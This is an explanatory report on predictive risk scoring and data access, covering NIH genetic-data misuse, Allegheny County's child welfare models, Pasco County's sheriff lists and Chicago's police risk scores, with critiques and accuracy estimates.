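McIntire found records of at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which someone improperly released NIH's genetic data, used them for an unapproved purpose or left them open to theft. NIH says it has approved more than 92,000 requests in that time. That is about one known incident for every 1,460 approvals.

NIH confirmed 40 violations of its data rules between July 2018 and May 2024, though the true number is probably higher, according to GAO's report. Ten were failures to credit an NIH database, which GAO did not regard as a security matter. Seven involved research outside the approved request, another seven were security breaches such as compromised servers, and in three cases unapproved people used the data. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 and was still investigating nine in September 2024.

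All of these cases came to light because NIH staff noticed something in a researcher's progress report, the researcher confessed, or someone else complained. NIH did not audit users' security to look for breaches. Outsiders caught Pesta because he published. Kirkegaard had written in an email that data could be useful even for analyses "that one doesn't publish", since the group could still test its beliefs in private. Misuse of that kind would produce no publication for outsiders to complain about.

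US rules bar ABCD data from going to countries regarded as adversaries. McIntire describes a 2024 incident in which a researcher in China obtained the data by faking an affiliation with an American university.

The number of approvals is also uncertain. GAO's figures imply about 37,000 in fiscal year 2023 alone. Three such years would exceed NIH's total since 2007, so GAO and NIH probably count requests differently. A rate per request is a poor measure of how many people an incident affects. Pesta's approvals gave him data on more than 20,000 children.

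### Stricter security and its cost

GAO recommended that NIH check proactively whether researchers follow its rules. NIH had already tightened its security standards, and the new ones took effect in January 2025. Researchers must now keep restricted genetic data on computers that meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for sensitive information. The standard has 110 requirements, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025). Wake Forest had more than 25 teams working on them, and in October 2025 it suspended its researchers' access to NIH's restricted data until it could comply.

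*New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026, in *Science*) describes how the rules affected Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville. He wanted only brain scans and questionnaires from the ABCD Study, but the rules covered all of the study's data because some of it was genetic. His group lost access for two months before finding a limited, temporary workaround, and his research has slowed while he is working towards tenure.

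NIH (2025) has proposed going further by requiring controlled access for most human genetic data and for images of the head or face. The ABCD researchers, whose data the group had misused, are among the opponents. They told The Transmitter (*Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human-data access policy*, 2026) that compliance could cost an institution hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars and would burden younger scientists and poorer universities most. They want security to match the risk that someone could identify the participants. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, agrees that few NIH-funded datasets need protection designed for national security.

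Most of these measures protect data from hackers and foreign governments. They would have made it harder for Pesta to work on a home computer, but they do not check whether applicants are telling the truth about their research. Applicants for the ABCD data must now also take training in responsible use, belong to an approved institution and have no record of data misuse. Pesta could have met these conditions in 2020 by taking the training, because he was still a tenured professor and NIH had not yet found against him. A rule against giving new data to anyone under investigation would have stopped him, with almost no burden on researchers like Lynn.

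### Is it censorship to refuse "stigmatizing" research?

NIH discourages "stigmatizing research" that could promote negative stereotypes. Adam Candeub, the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, argued against this policy in a 2024 law review article, comparing it to the persecution of Galileo. He believes a liberal society should support the search for truth even when the results are unsettling. Pesta likewise says he lost his job for asking unpopular questions.

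The courts rejected Pesta's claim. White noted that the university had approved his sabbatical knowing its subject, and that a panel including members of his own union had supported the dismissal "irrespective of the content" of his research. Some evidence supported him. One investigator wanted the committee's report to condemn the subject of his work as unethical, and the committee apparently never passed on his questions to the scientists who had accused him, which White called "concerning". She found that these faults did not show that the university had punished him for his views.

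The access policy needs a separate defence because it does take account of the research topic. The best defence is that refusing someone data does not stop them from making an argument. The volunteers let researchers use their DNA on certain terms, and a scientist's freedom to publish does not include a right to use it on other terms. White adds the practical point that people would be less willing to join studies if NIH allowed degrading uses of their data.

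This answers the comparison with Galileo, but it doesn't settle who decides what counts as stigmatizing. In *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, the bioethicist Sabrina Derrington condemns the group's work but warns that judging whether a research question is appropriate leaves the system open to bias and political change. Within weeks of President Trump's return to office in 2025, NIH had already removed references to skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of stigmatizing research for one large genetic database.

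Basing decisions about access on what the volunteers consented to would make the rule depend less on who is in government. But the ABCD Study told families that its research could lead to discoveries about how DNA affects behaviour, which is broad enough for the group to claim that its work fits. To settle such a case, a consent form would have to explicitly rule out comparing intelligence between races.

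### Checking the analysis as well as the application

NIH already has a different arrangement for All of Us, which aims to enrol at least a million Americans. Researchers must analyse the data on the programme's own cloud platform. According to GAO, the programme carries out random audits, and the system sends an alert when someone moves a large amount of data. Derrington recommends using this approach more widely.

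Pesta could have given All of Us the same description of his research, but he would have had no downloaded file to upload to a Dutch server or leave on a home computer. NIH could have cut off the whole group by closing one account, and an auditor could have compared the analyses he ran with the ones he had proposed. Such checks require skilled staff, and NIH officials told GAO that comprehensive checks would be difficult given the amount of research they oversee. Moving the ABCD data to a platform like that of All of Us now would stop future applicants from downloading them, but would not retrieve copies that earlier users have kept.

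## Two child welfare models in one county: one offers help, one informs investigations

NIH relied on researchers to describe their plans honestly, but it could cut off a researcher who had not. No outside body has that role when a government department makes predictions for its own use. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million people, the Department of Human Services (DHS) holds the records, calculates the scores, pays for help for families and investigates parents. It uses one model to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and another to choose which parents of newborns to offer intensive help. It has promised never to use the second model to help decide which reports to investigate.

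### Two models built on the same records

Both models draw on the county's data warehouse, which combines records from child welfare, jails, homelessness services and other agencies. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, now at the University of North Carolina, worked on both.

The older model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, dates from August 2016. When someone reports a family to the child abuse hotline, the tool gives the call screener a score from 1 to 20. The screener and a supervisor weigh it with everything else they know and decide whether to open an investigation. For the highest scores, the system recommends an investigation by default, but the supervisor can override it.

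Hello Baby began in September 2020. About six weeks after a birth, analysts score the family from 1 to 20 unless the parents have opted out. Under the original design, the 5 per cent with the highest scores get an offer of intensive help, known as the Priority tier. A social worker and a second specialist work with the family until the child turns three, and can help with nappies, rent, child care or treatment for addiction. Families with somewhat lower scores hear from a neighbourhood family centre, and everyone else gets general information and a helpline.

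| | Family Screening Tool | Hello Baby |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it scores | Families someone has reported | Nearly all families with a newborn |
| What it predicts | Removal of the child if the agency takes up the report | Removal before the child's third birthday |
| Who is meant to see the score | Call screeners and supervisors | Analysts only |
| What a high score can lead to | An investigation | An offer the parents may decline |

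The county started Hello Baby because many children were harmed before anyone reported their families to its hotline. Nearly 80 per cent of the children who died or almost died from abuse or neglect between 2009 and 2016 were under three, and in about half of those cases nobody had reported the family beforehand. In Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023), director Erin Dalton points out that even perfect decisions about reported families would have missed that half.

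Hello Baby, the model used to offer help, leaves out health records because the county has them only for people who use government-funded care. The screening tool, which informs investigations, does take account of parents' mental health and substance use. This raises a fairness problem, because a parent who pays for a private therapist doesn't appear in the county's health records, while a poorer parent with the same illness who uses government-funded care does.

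### How well the newborn score predicts

Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, used the records of 52,520 children born to county residents between 2012 and 2015. The authorities had removed about 18 per 1,000 of these children from home before the age of three because of abuse or neglect. The researchers built the model on 39,365 of the births and tested it on the other 13,155, keeping siblings in the same group so that the test would not include families used to build the model.

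The method, a form of regression called LASSO, weights each fact about a family and drops those that add little to the prediction. *Hello Baby Ethical Review* (Daro, 2019), which the county commissioned, lists the facts kept at that stage. They include smoking in pregnancy, months the parents had spent in jail, spells of homelessness and earlier reports of neglect, even those the county had chosen not to investigate.

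The top 5 per cent of the test group is about 658 children. The authorities had removed about 131 of them (19.9 per cent), which was 54 per cent of all removals in the test group. Precision is therefore about 20 per cent and recall about 54 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the two figures the other way round, which is impossible because a precision of 54 per cent would mean about 356 removals among the flagged children, and the whole test group had only about 240.

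Officials and a court decide whether to remove a child, so a model that predicts removal may partly predict officials' habits. Sarah Morris, a Denver lawyer who works with the state office that represents parents, made this objection to child welfare algorithms in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* If an agency has removed children from some kinds of family too readily, a model trained on its past decisions will predict more removals from those kinds of family.

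Vaithianathan and colleagues have a partial answer. They compared the scores with events that do not depend on a caseworker's judgement, and found that children in the top group were 5.5 times as likely as the rest to die or nearly die through violence, accident or maltreatment. When they instead selected families on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, or mothers aged 19 or under, the figure was about 3. Both developers receive continuing funding for work with the county, but bureaucratic habit does not easily explain the results for deaths and near-deaths.

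The score also misses most accidental, violent and maltreatment deaths. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions*, 23 per cent of them were in the high-risk group. Daro notes that some were likely missed because first-time parents, about 40 per cent of the total, have had less chance to build up the kind of record that produces a high score.

The county has since widened the Priority tier to include families scoring 19 as well as 20, according to Lysy's *Hello Baby*, a retelling of a federal evaluation. This doubles the flagged group to about 1,316 in a test group of that size. Even if the flagged children included all of the roughly 240 later removed, precision would be at most about 18 per cent.

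### What a false alarm costs

Of the original 658 flagged families, about 527 would have kept their children without any extra help, so there were about four false alarms for every correct flag.

When a flag leads to an offer, most of those 527 families lose very little. An outreach worker tries up to five times to reach the mother, starting with a text message, and she can ignore the messages if she isn't interested. If she accepts, she may get formula, a car seat or help with the rent, which are useful to many parents who were never going to lose a child. The main drawback is that the programme may have given a place to this family instead of one that needed it more. Vaithianathan and colleagues call such errors "unlikely to be harmful".

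If hotline staff used the same list to open investigations, a caseworker would visit each home to carry out the safety and risk assessments that the state requires, and the parents could not simply ignore the visit. The record would stay in the warehouse, where it could raise the family's score when the next baby came. If one in 50 of the 527 investigations ended in a mistaken removal, ten or eleven children would be taken from their homes because of the list.

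A simple inequality captures the difference. Flagging does more good than harm if

131 × average gain from a correct flag > 527 × average loss from a false alarm

or, dividing through, if the average gain is more than four times the average loss. With an offer, the loss is close to zero, so even modest help is enough. With an investigation, the gain has to be very large. It is when the investigation saves a child's life, but removals in the county were about ten times as common as deaths and near-deaths of the kind the researchers counted, so most correct flags do not involve a child who would otherwise have died.

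The real screening tool scores families whom someone has already reported, rather than selecting newborns for investigation from a list. The base rate of removal is higher among reported families, which raises precision. Those families might also be investigated without a score. But the mistakes the tool contributes to do more harm than a mistaken offer of help.

### Complaints about the screening tool

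Andrew and Lauren Hackney took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital in 2021, on their doctor's advice, because she was not feeding properly. The baby recovered, but the county took her into custody. Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and Andrew has lasting damage from a stroke. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, told the ABA Journal that when they asked how to get their daughter back, a caseworker answered, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." Almost two years later the child had not come home, and her parents saw her for a few hours a week.

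Frank filed a complaint with the US Justice Department alleging unlawful discrimination against disabled people, and filed or assisted with similar complaints for two other families. Frank says the department opened an investigation in February 2023. It declined to comment to the ABA Journal and does not appear to have announced a finding since.

The American Civil Liberties Union asked the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) to examine the tool. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* explains that using county mental health services for a condition such as attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder can raise a parent's score. Parents cannot remove these records of service use, so HRDAG objects that the tool casts "permanent suspicion" on them. HRDAG found that the tool could be discriminating against disabled parents, but this does not show that it has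 changed the outcome for any particular family.

Putnam-Hornstein replied that every child welfare risk assessment she knows of, on paper or on a computer, considers parents' mental health and substance use. These factors are relevant, since untreated addiction can endanger a baby, but her reply doesn't address the objection about permanence. An old database entry may count against a parent who is now well, whereas a caseworker can ask how the parent is doing. Seeking treatment may also be a sign that a parent is coping, and the tool could penalize them for it.

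The county designed its system so that only hotline staff see the screening scores and investigators begin without them. In the Hackneys' case, if Frank's account is right, a caseworker learned the score or its meaning anyway. Parents would have difficulty finding this out. An ACLU lawyer told the ABA Journal that she knew of no agency that discloses the score to the parents it investigates or to their lawyers.

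The effect of such scores on decisions may be smaller than either side assumes. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) examine word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar score. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention only to very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they seldom changed their decision to match it. Instead, they explained it away, saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and did not account for the family's situation.

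That gives less reason to fear that a number will replace human judgement, but also less reason to buy the tool. Caseworkers did notice scores like 20, though, so a family with that score has little reason to feel reassured. And in the highest-risk cases, Allegheny's system starts from a recommendation to investigate, which goes further than giving staff a score they can ignore.

### Promises the county made to itself

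Hello Baby depends on parents believing that the county will not use the score against them. DHS has told them that no child welfare worker will ever see the score, that refusing help will not lead to a report, and that the model will be used only for voluntary programmes. The county's *Hello Baby* web page describes the programme as "unaffiliated with child protective services", although the same department runs both.

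Other county documents qualify several of these promises, including three from Allegheny County DHS in 2020: *Answers for Parents about the Predictive Risk Model*, a script for outreach staff; *Child Welfare Status and Hello Baby Involvement*, which sets out procedures; and *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model*.

| What the county told parents | What its other documents provide |
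|---|---|
| It will not keep the information the algorithm generates | Analysts' databases keep scores permanently for research and validation |
| The organisation offering help gets only a name and contact details | The Priority provider can look up the family's child welfare records |
| Child welfare staff will never have the score | After a new report, a caseworker can see that the family uses Hello Baby and ask its staff for information |

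The second discrepancy arose despite objections from some residents, who wanted the helpers to meet a family and hear its story before looking at any records. The county and its partners decided that background information would help staff approach parents.

The third lets a caseworker who knows that a family is in the Priority tier guess that its score was high, without seeing the number. The county replies that hospitals and community groups also refer families, so being in the programme does not prove anything about a family's score. Those referrals make the guess less certain, but a caseworker can still make it.

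Deleting the scores would not solve the problem either, according to Michael Veale, a technology policy specialist at University College London who reviewed the plans at the county's request (*Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, 2019). The model always gives the same score for the same record, so anyone with the model and the data could recalculate a deleted score in moments. The county has good reason to keep both because auditors need them, so the only real protection is a rule about what officials may do.

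Veale therefore recommended a public, legally binding declaration of what the model is for, which outsiders could ask a court to enforce and the county could not change quietly. As an example of what can go wrong, Veale cited Britain's use of school records in immigration enforcement. Police in the United States have also obtained school records.

The county has given two different answers to this recommendation. In its FAQ, it "commits to this recommendation" and pledges to use the model only for voluntary services "as described here and updated over time". The words "and updated over time" leave the county free to change the description. In its formal response to Veale, it says a task force on public algorithms will examine the question. Neither document gives parents a way to enforce the pledge or sets a penalty for breaking it.

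DHS says it will audit who looks at the information, but it would be checking itself, and it is also the body most likely to want another use for the information. A parent can see some service records online, but not whether an investigator has looked up the score. An outside auditor with the database's access logs could check. But when Veale called for outside audits, the county answered that it already invites researchers to use its data, which is not the same as an outside audit.

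In *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022), the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), a group that campaigns against needless removals, imagines how the pledge might end. A father kills a three-year-old whom caseworkers had visited and left at home. Someone leaks that Hello Baby had given the family a high score. A legislator proposes a law named after the child, and the department orders full sharing before the law passes. NCCPR treats this as certain and cites no case in which investigators have used a Hello Baby score. But the scenario is believable, because officials would face pressure when the pledge looked hardest to defend, and they could drop it by changing a policy document.

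### Consent by postcard

Parents hear about the scoring in hospital and again by post. They are included unless they opt out by postcard, website or phone within two weeks of the second notice. Daro, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, wrote that this "passive consent" is appropriate only if the risk to participants is minimal and asking for written approval is not practical. Daro advised the county either to have an institutional review board approve it, as universities do for research on people, or to explain why it did not ask parents to opt in.

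DHS replied that it has no such board, and that running the model "commits clients to nothing" because parents can still refuse the services. NCCPR answers that a parent who misses the postcard has already given up something, because the county has combined the family's records and produced a score it could use later. It adds that hospital staff could just as easily hand out an opt-in form.

NCCPR is right that an opt-in form is practical, so the county's system does not clearly meet Daro's second condition. The county does not mention the difficulty with opting in, which is that parents who have already had trouble with child welfare have the most reason to refuse, and they are the people it most wants to reach. On the first condition, Daro thought that the scoring itself added no risk, but that is true only as long as the county keeps its pledge. In a statement that NCCPR quotes, California's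 social services department took a stricter view, calling the scoring of whole populations in this way "unethical" and an overreach by government.

Accepting help also brings a risk of being reported, because Hello Baby staff must by law report suspected abuse and see more of a family when they visit every fortnight. Daro warned that knowing a family was high-risk could make workers less forgiving of small problems. About 40 per cent of Priority families were expected to already have an open child welfare case when the baby was born. The county promised to train staff to tell neglect from poverty, and cited research finding that extra scrutiny has a trivial effect.

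Daro also argued that if a visit leads to an earlier report and the child escapes serious harm, the outcome is as valuable as one in which no report is needed. Many people would agree, but a mother who accepted a box of nappies had not consented to a visit that could lead to a report unless someone told her it could. Daro therefore wanted outreach workers to explain this at the start.

In October 2023, after these reviews, the county introduced a second algorithm that scores families as soon as a hospital refers them, without waiting for birth records. The county says that these referrals need the family's consent. Agreeing to a referral is more active than ignoring a postcard, but it is not the same as agreeing to be scored, and these families no longer have two weeks to object before they are scored.

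### Whether the offers have helped

Early enrollment was modest. The county identified 6,218 of the 30,682 babies born between September 2020 and June 2023 as belonging to families in the top two tiers, and 2,355 of those families enrolled. DHS says that none objected to the contact.

Outreach later improved. Lery and Benatar (2026) found in *Hello Baby* that by 2023 staff were reaching 79 per cent of Priority families. Of those reached, 41 per cent enrolled, and 36 per cent of those enrolled went on to use further services. So out of every 100 Priority families, about 32 enrolled and 12 used further services. Most of the families reached declined, which is some evidence that the offer really is voluntary.

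*Hello Baby* (Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou, 2026) compares children born during the programme with those born in the county before it. Investigations fell, as did substantiated investigations, in which the agency concluded that maltreatment had occurred. Placements in foster care did not fall, although removal from home is the outcome the model predicts and the programme was built to prevent.

The help could be useful even though no effect on placements has been found. Suppose enrolling halved the chance of removal. If Priority families account for 54 per cent of removals and 32 per cent of these families enrol, removals across the county would fall by 0.5 × 0.32 × 0.54, or about 9 per cent, assuming that enrolled families would otherwise be as much at risk as other Priority families. Ordinary year-to-year variation could hide a change of that size.

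The small number of families that Hello Baby works with closely is also a reason for caution about the good results. To cause a clear fall in investigations countywide, the programme would have to work extremely well or affect many families outside the top tier. It also began during the pandemic, and around the same time the county set up a fund offering up to $700 to families in crisis, whether or not they were in the programme. Huhr and colleagues compared the county only with its own past, so they cannot separate the effects of the programme, the pandemic and the fund. They say a stronger causal claim will require the improvement to last.

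The county had planned a better test. Veale's review describes a randomised trial that would offer the intensive service to 240 high-scoring families a year and withhold it from another 110. Veale was uneasy about withholding help from families in need and suggested comparing hospitals inside and outside the scheme instead. With a removal rate of about 20 per cent, one year of the trial would have measured the effect only to within about 9 percentage points, so the trial would have needed several years to detect anything smaller than a very large reduction in removals.

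Hello Baby's intensive tiers started in the Mon Valley, home to about a quarter of the county's population, and did not cover the whole county until 2022. This let evaluators compare outcomes without a trial. During those first years, they could compare babies born in the Mon Valley with babies born in the rest of the county, who were also born during the pandemic but in an area without the intensive tiers.

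## Police lists of people predicted to offend, and programmes that offered help instead

Allegheny County has promised that its child abuse investigators will never use the scores it uses to decide whom to offer help. In Pasco County, Florida, schools kept records to find pupils who needed help, and the sheriff's office used those records to list children it thought might become criminals. In Chicago, the police used arrest records to list people at risk of gun violence, and a few years later a group of charities and researchers used the same kind of records to choose men for paid jobs.

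### School records in a sheriff's office

Pasco's school district runs an Early Warning System that tracks every pupil's grades, attendance and behaviour, and tells parents when their child is falling behind. The district paid the sheriff $2.3 million a year to station 32 deputies in its middle and high schools, and gave the sheriff's office access to the system. In November 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the sheriff's office was combining the school data with state child welfare records and its own files on runaways, curfew violations and who was friends with whom.

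The office scored each child in 16 categories and gave one of four labels in each: on track, at risk, off track or critical. A single D on a report card, three absences in a quarter or a parent in prison was enough for an "at risk" label. The final list named 420 of more than 30,000 pupils. Far more pupils than that get a D, so the office must have applied some further test.

Schools and families knew nothing about the list. The sheriff's office said that only one analyst and the deputies based in schools saw it, and that deputies used it only to offer "mentorship" and "resources", such as fishing trips and clothes. It said the list was also meant to find children at risk of self-harm, drug use or becoming victims of crime. But the 82-page manual that school-based deputies had to read does not mention these risks. According to Lieberman (2020), in Education Week, the manual describes the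 children as "destined to a life of crime". It also encourages deputies to use their relationships with pupils to collect information for investigations. One deputy's annual review praised him for filing nearly two dozen reports on interviews with at-risk children.

A single campaign could combine offers of help with police work. In the summer of 2011, school deputies made hundreds of home visits to at-risk children. They offered support, but they also asked about local crimes and arrested children who had broken curfew or probation.

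The office defended its method with research linking repeated childhood trauma to later violence. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose work the manual cites, told the Times that the link is far too weak to support predictions about individuals. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of the 30,000 pupils will go on to commit serious crimes and that the list includes 60 of them. A random list of 420 would include about four, so this list would be much better than chance but still wrong about 360 of its 420 names. Newer research suggests that the real list was probably less accurate. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict* (2026) tested models that predicted hundreds of life outcomes from a long-running survey of young people and their carers, and found that they performed poorly.

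### What student privacy law allowed

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a federal law, generally requires American schools to get a parent's consent before they give a pupil's records to outsiders. One exception covers school officials who need the records for their work. A deputy stationed in a school can count as a school official while working under the school's control, but may use the records only for school purposes and may not pass them on to the rest of the sheriff's office. Schools may also release records in an emergency if they can point to a specific and serious threat, but they must note in the pupil's file what they released and why.

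Student Privacy Compass' *The Trouble With Pasco County's Predictive Policing Program* concludes that the sheriff's office broke both FERPA and its contract with the school board. The office's manual told school deputies to have a colleague check on a listed pupil who was absent, and suggested using attendance records to see whether a pupil had been out of school when a crime took place. The contract let analysts use the data to make schools safer and to find pupils who needed services, but did not mention using the data for police work elsewhere in the county.

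The sheriff's office replied that it had the data lawfully and needed them to keep schools safe. It cited a state commission on the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, which had urged schools and police to share more information. That is a serious reason for sharing, but FERPA's emergency exception already lets a school warn the police about a pupil who makes a threat. The exception does not cover continuously giving the police every pupil's grades.

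The law relied on the school district to check how the sheriff used its data, and the district did not. When reporters told the superintendent, Kurt Browning, about the list, he said he had to assume that the sheriff was using the data for "official law enforcement purposes", as their agreement required. Parents can complain to the US Department of Education, but they are unlikely to do so if they don't know about a list. Some parents asked the sheriff's office for their child's records, without success. A congressman called for a federal investigation in January 2021, and the education department declined to comment, according to the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Congressman Urges Probe of Pasco School Data Program*.

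The Justice Department reached a settlement with Pasco's school district over its treatment of disabled pupils, including how often it referred them to the police. The district's schools were twice as likely to suspend disabled pupils as others, and the sheriff's list drew on discipline records, so the settlement may have made those records fairer. But it did not directly address the sheriff's programme, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*.

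### Repeated visits to "prolific offenders"

The sheriff's office ran a separate programme that used people's criminal histories and social connections to predict who would break the law again. Deputies repeatedly went to the homes of the people it targeted without evidence of a new crime, in what the office called prolific offender checks. About one in ten of those people were teenagers.

Deputies used these visits to find reasons for citations, such as long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets, according to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the law firm that sued the sheriff. In one email the firm obtained, a deputy described the aim as making people on the list "move away or go to prison". A colleague reported that his main achievement of the year was helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses. In one video, a deputy tells a mother, who had no score of her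 own, that she is getting citations because her son is on the list.

Four residents sued in March 2021, and the sheriff, Chris Nocco, settled just before trial in December 2024. In the agreement, which the Institute for Justice (2024) published, Nocco accepted that deputies went beyond an ordinary visitor's right to knock on a door, including by coming at night. He also accepted that they interfered with the residents' family relationships and liberty, which the First and Fourteenth Amendments protect. A risk fund for Florida's sheriffs paid the four residents $105,000 in total, and the residents covered their own legal costs.

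The two sides disagree about what the sheriff conceded. Wilson calls the agreement an admission that the programme violated the Constitution. In a statement quoted in Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024), the sheriff calls it "strictly a financial decision" to avoid a costly trial, and notes that a court had found the written policies constitutional. The agreement supports each side in part, since it describes visits that broke constitutional limits but also includes the sheriff's denial of liability. The court had ruled only that the policies were not unconstitutional on their face, and had left for trial whether deputies had applied them unlawfully to these four people.

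The sheriff also promised never to return to a "substantially similar" process of naming prolific offenders and repeatedly visiting them without suspicion. A federal court can enforce this promise, unlike Allegheny County's pledge to parents. But the sheriff's promise covers the combination of list and visits, so a new list that led to something other than repeated visits might fall outside it. The agreement does not mention the school list.

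Another lawsuit challenged the office's secrecy about the people it had flagged. The Florida branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations had asked for data on the programme with names removed, and the office refused to release anything. In May 2025 a state appeal court ruled that the refusal was unlawful, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which led the case. The office should have released the records with any confidential parts blacked out, and had to pay the other side's legal fees. The court did not decide whether the office had been entitled to make the lists.

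### What the warnings achieve in schools

Schools record grades and absences anyway, but turning them into a warning about each child adds a risk that someone will misuse the warning, and the benefit to pupils has been hard to find. Perdomo and colleagues studied Wisconsin's dropout scores and could not rule out that they had no effect on graduation. They also summarise two randomised trials. In one, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states got an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer of their pupils were chronically absent, but suspensions and the share of pupils with low grades had not changed. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

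These results may reflect a lack of help more than a lack of accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that Wisconsin, which ran its system from 2012 to 2023, never told schools exactly how to act on the scores and never systematically recorded what they did. The state therefore would not have known whether a school had given its flagged pupils tutors or no help at all.

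Sending help to struggling schools, as Perdomo and colleagues propose for Wisconsin, would also avoid naming children. Five schools account for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts, and among pupils in the same school, facts such as test scores and race add little to predictions of who will graduate.

Labelling individual pupils by risk affects their privacy. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that Wisconsin schools received a list of their pupils twice a year, with a green, yellow or red label beside each name. A police force that obtained the list could pick out the children marked red, whereas a ranking of schools would not give it any names. With only a ranking of schools, Pasco's sheriff might still have asked for grades and absences, but the schools would not have already sorted the children by risk.

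### Chicago's list of likely victims

The Chicago Police Department began scoring people in 2012 for what it called the Strategic Subject List. The programme received $3.8 million in federal grants over its life. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), of the research organisation RAND, evaluated the version that the police introduced in March 2013.

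That version predicted who would be murdered, using a person's connections to earlier murder victims. A man had a direct link if the police had once arrested him with someone who later died by homicide, and an indirect link if they had arrested him with someone who had a direct link from another arrest. The model counted both kinds over five years and gave recent ones more weight. The police then used the scores and their own judgement to choose 426 people.

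Chicago had 405 homicides over the following year, and three of the victims were among the 426 people on the list. Precision and recall were therefore both about 0.7 per cent. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be murdered as the average Chicagoan, but murder is so rare that more than 99 in 100 of them were not murdered that year.

Each district commander received a list of names and almost no guidance on what to do with it. Most told their officers to visit the people on it or to make contact if they came across them. In the few planning meetings where senior officers gave advice, one suggestion was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences, for which they would soon be released, and find ways to detain them for longer. Only one of the 22 districts had a formal programme, in which the commander and someone from a charity that arranges services for former offenders visited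 people to warn them of the danger they faced.

The RAND researchers compared the 426 people on the list with people who were not on it, matched on risk score, arrest history and other characteristics. Those on the list had more contact with the police but were no less likely to be shot or killed. Their odds of arrest for a shooting were 2.88 times those of the comparison group. This figure is uncertain because only nine people on the list and five in the comparison group were arrested for a shooting. Homicides in the city were falling, but the decline began before the list existed.

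The researchers found little sign that being on the list had driven people to violence. Police officers told them that arrests had increased because officers looked through the list for suspects after shootings. If so, the police were using a model built to predict who was in danger as a source of leads. The arrests may well have been justified, but people the model had identified as likely victims got extra scrutiny and no measurable protection.

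### What the inspector general found

By July 2018, 399,412 people had a risk score from the Chicago police, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The police scored everyone they had arrested within a four-year period, even for a minor offence, but did not score gunshot victims with no arrest record. They abandoned the scores in November 2019.

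Officers used the scores to help decide whom to refer to a Custom Notification Program, which was meant to connect people at risk with social services. A district commander could also use them to help choose repeat offenders for a programme that sought tougher prosecution. Some police officials told the inspector general that the scores were only for referrals to services, although the department's orders described both uses.

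Even the referral could hurt the person who received it. Under the department's rules, someone who had received a custom notification could face harsher charges if the police arrested them again, even if they had never been convicted of anything. The police therefore offered help and made a threat in the same visit, and the threat still applied if the person refused the help.

All sworn officers could see the scores, and nobody monitored how they used them. Police officials said that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff had an agreement to receive the scores, and prosecutors sometimes received them too. The sheriff's staff used them partly for a voluntary programme in jail on conflict and anger. From 2015, the scores also appeared in arrest reports. None of these agencies got guidance on how to use them.

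The police also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man's score did not change whether he stayed out of trouble or was arrested repeatedly. One commander guessed that about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data confirmed 16 per cent as gang members. RAND's evaluation covered only the first version and came too late to help. When RAND published it, the police announced that they were already using the fifth version, and nobody had evaluated the ones in between.

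### A job offer for men at the same risk

The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, or READI Chicago, began in August 2017, while the police list was still in use. Heartland Alliance, an anti-poverty charity, ran it with local organisations in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. It offered men 18 months of paid work, starting with jobs such as cleaning parks, together with cognitive behavioural therapy, in which small groups practised noticing the thoughts that lead to violence and responding differently. Participants could work 29.5 hours a week, initially at $11 an hour, and had to attend the therapy to keep the job.

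Men came into the programme by three routes. An algorithm identified some, using police records to rank men by their chance of being arrested for gun violence, or becoming a victim of it, in the next 18 months. Outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods recommended others. A smaller group came from prison and jail. Many of the men probably also had a police score, since 98 per cent had been arrested before.

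Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, tested the programme in a randomised trial. They offered a place to about half of 2,456 men, and the rest, the control group, could look for help elsewhere. They tracked both groups' arrests and injuries in police records for 20 months. The pandemic stopped recruitment short of the planned 3,000 and interrupted the programme's jobs.

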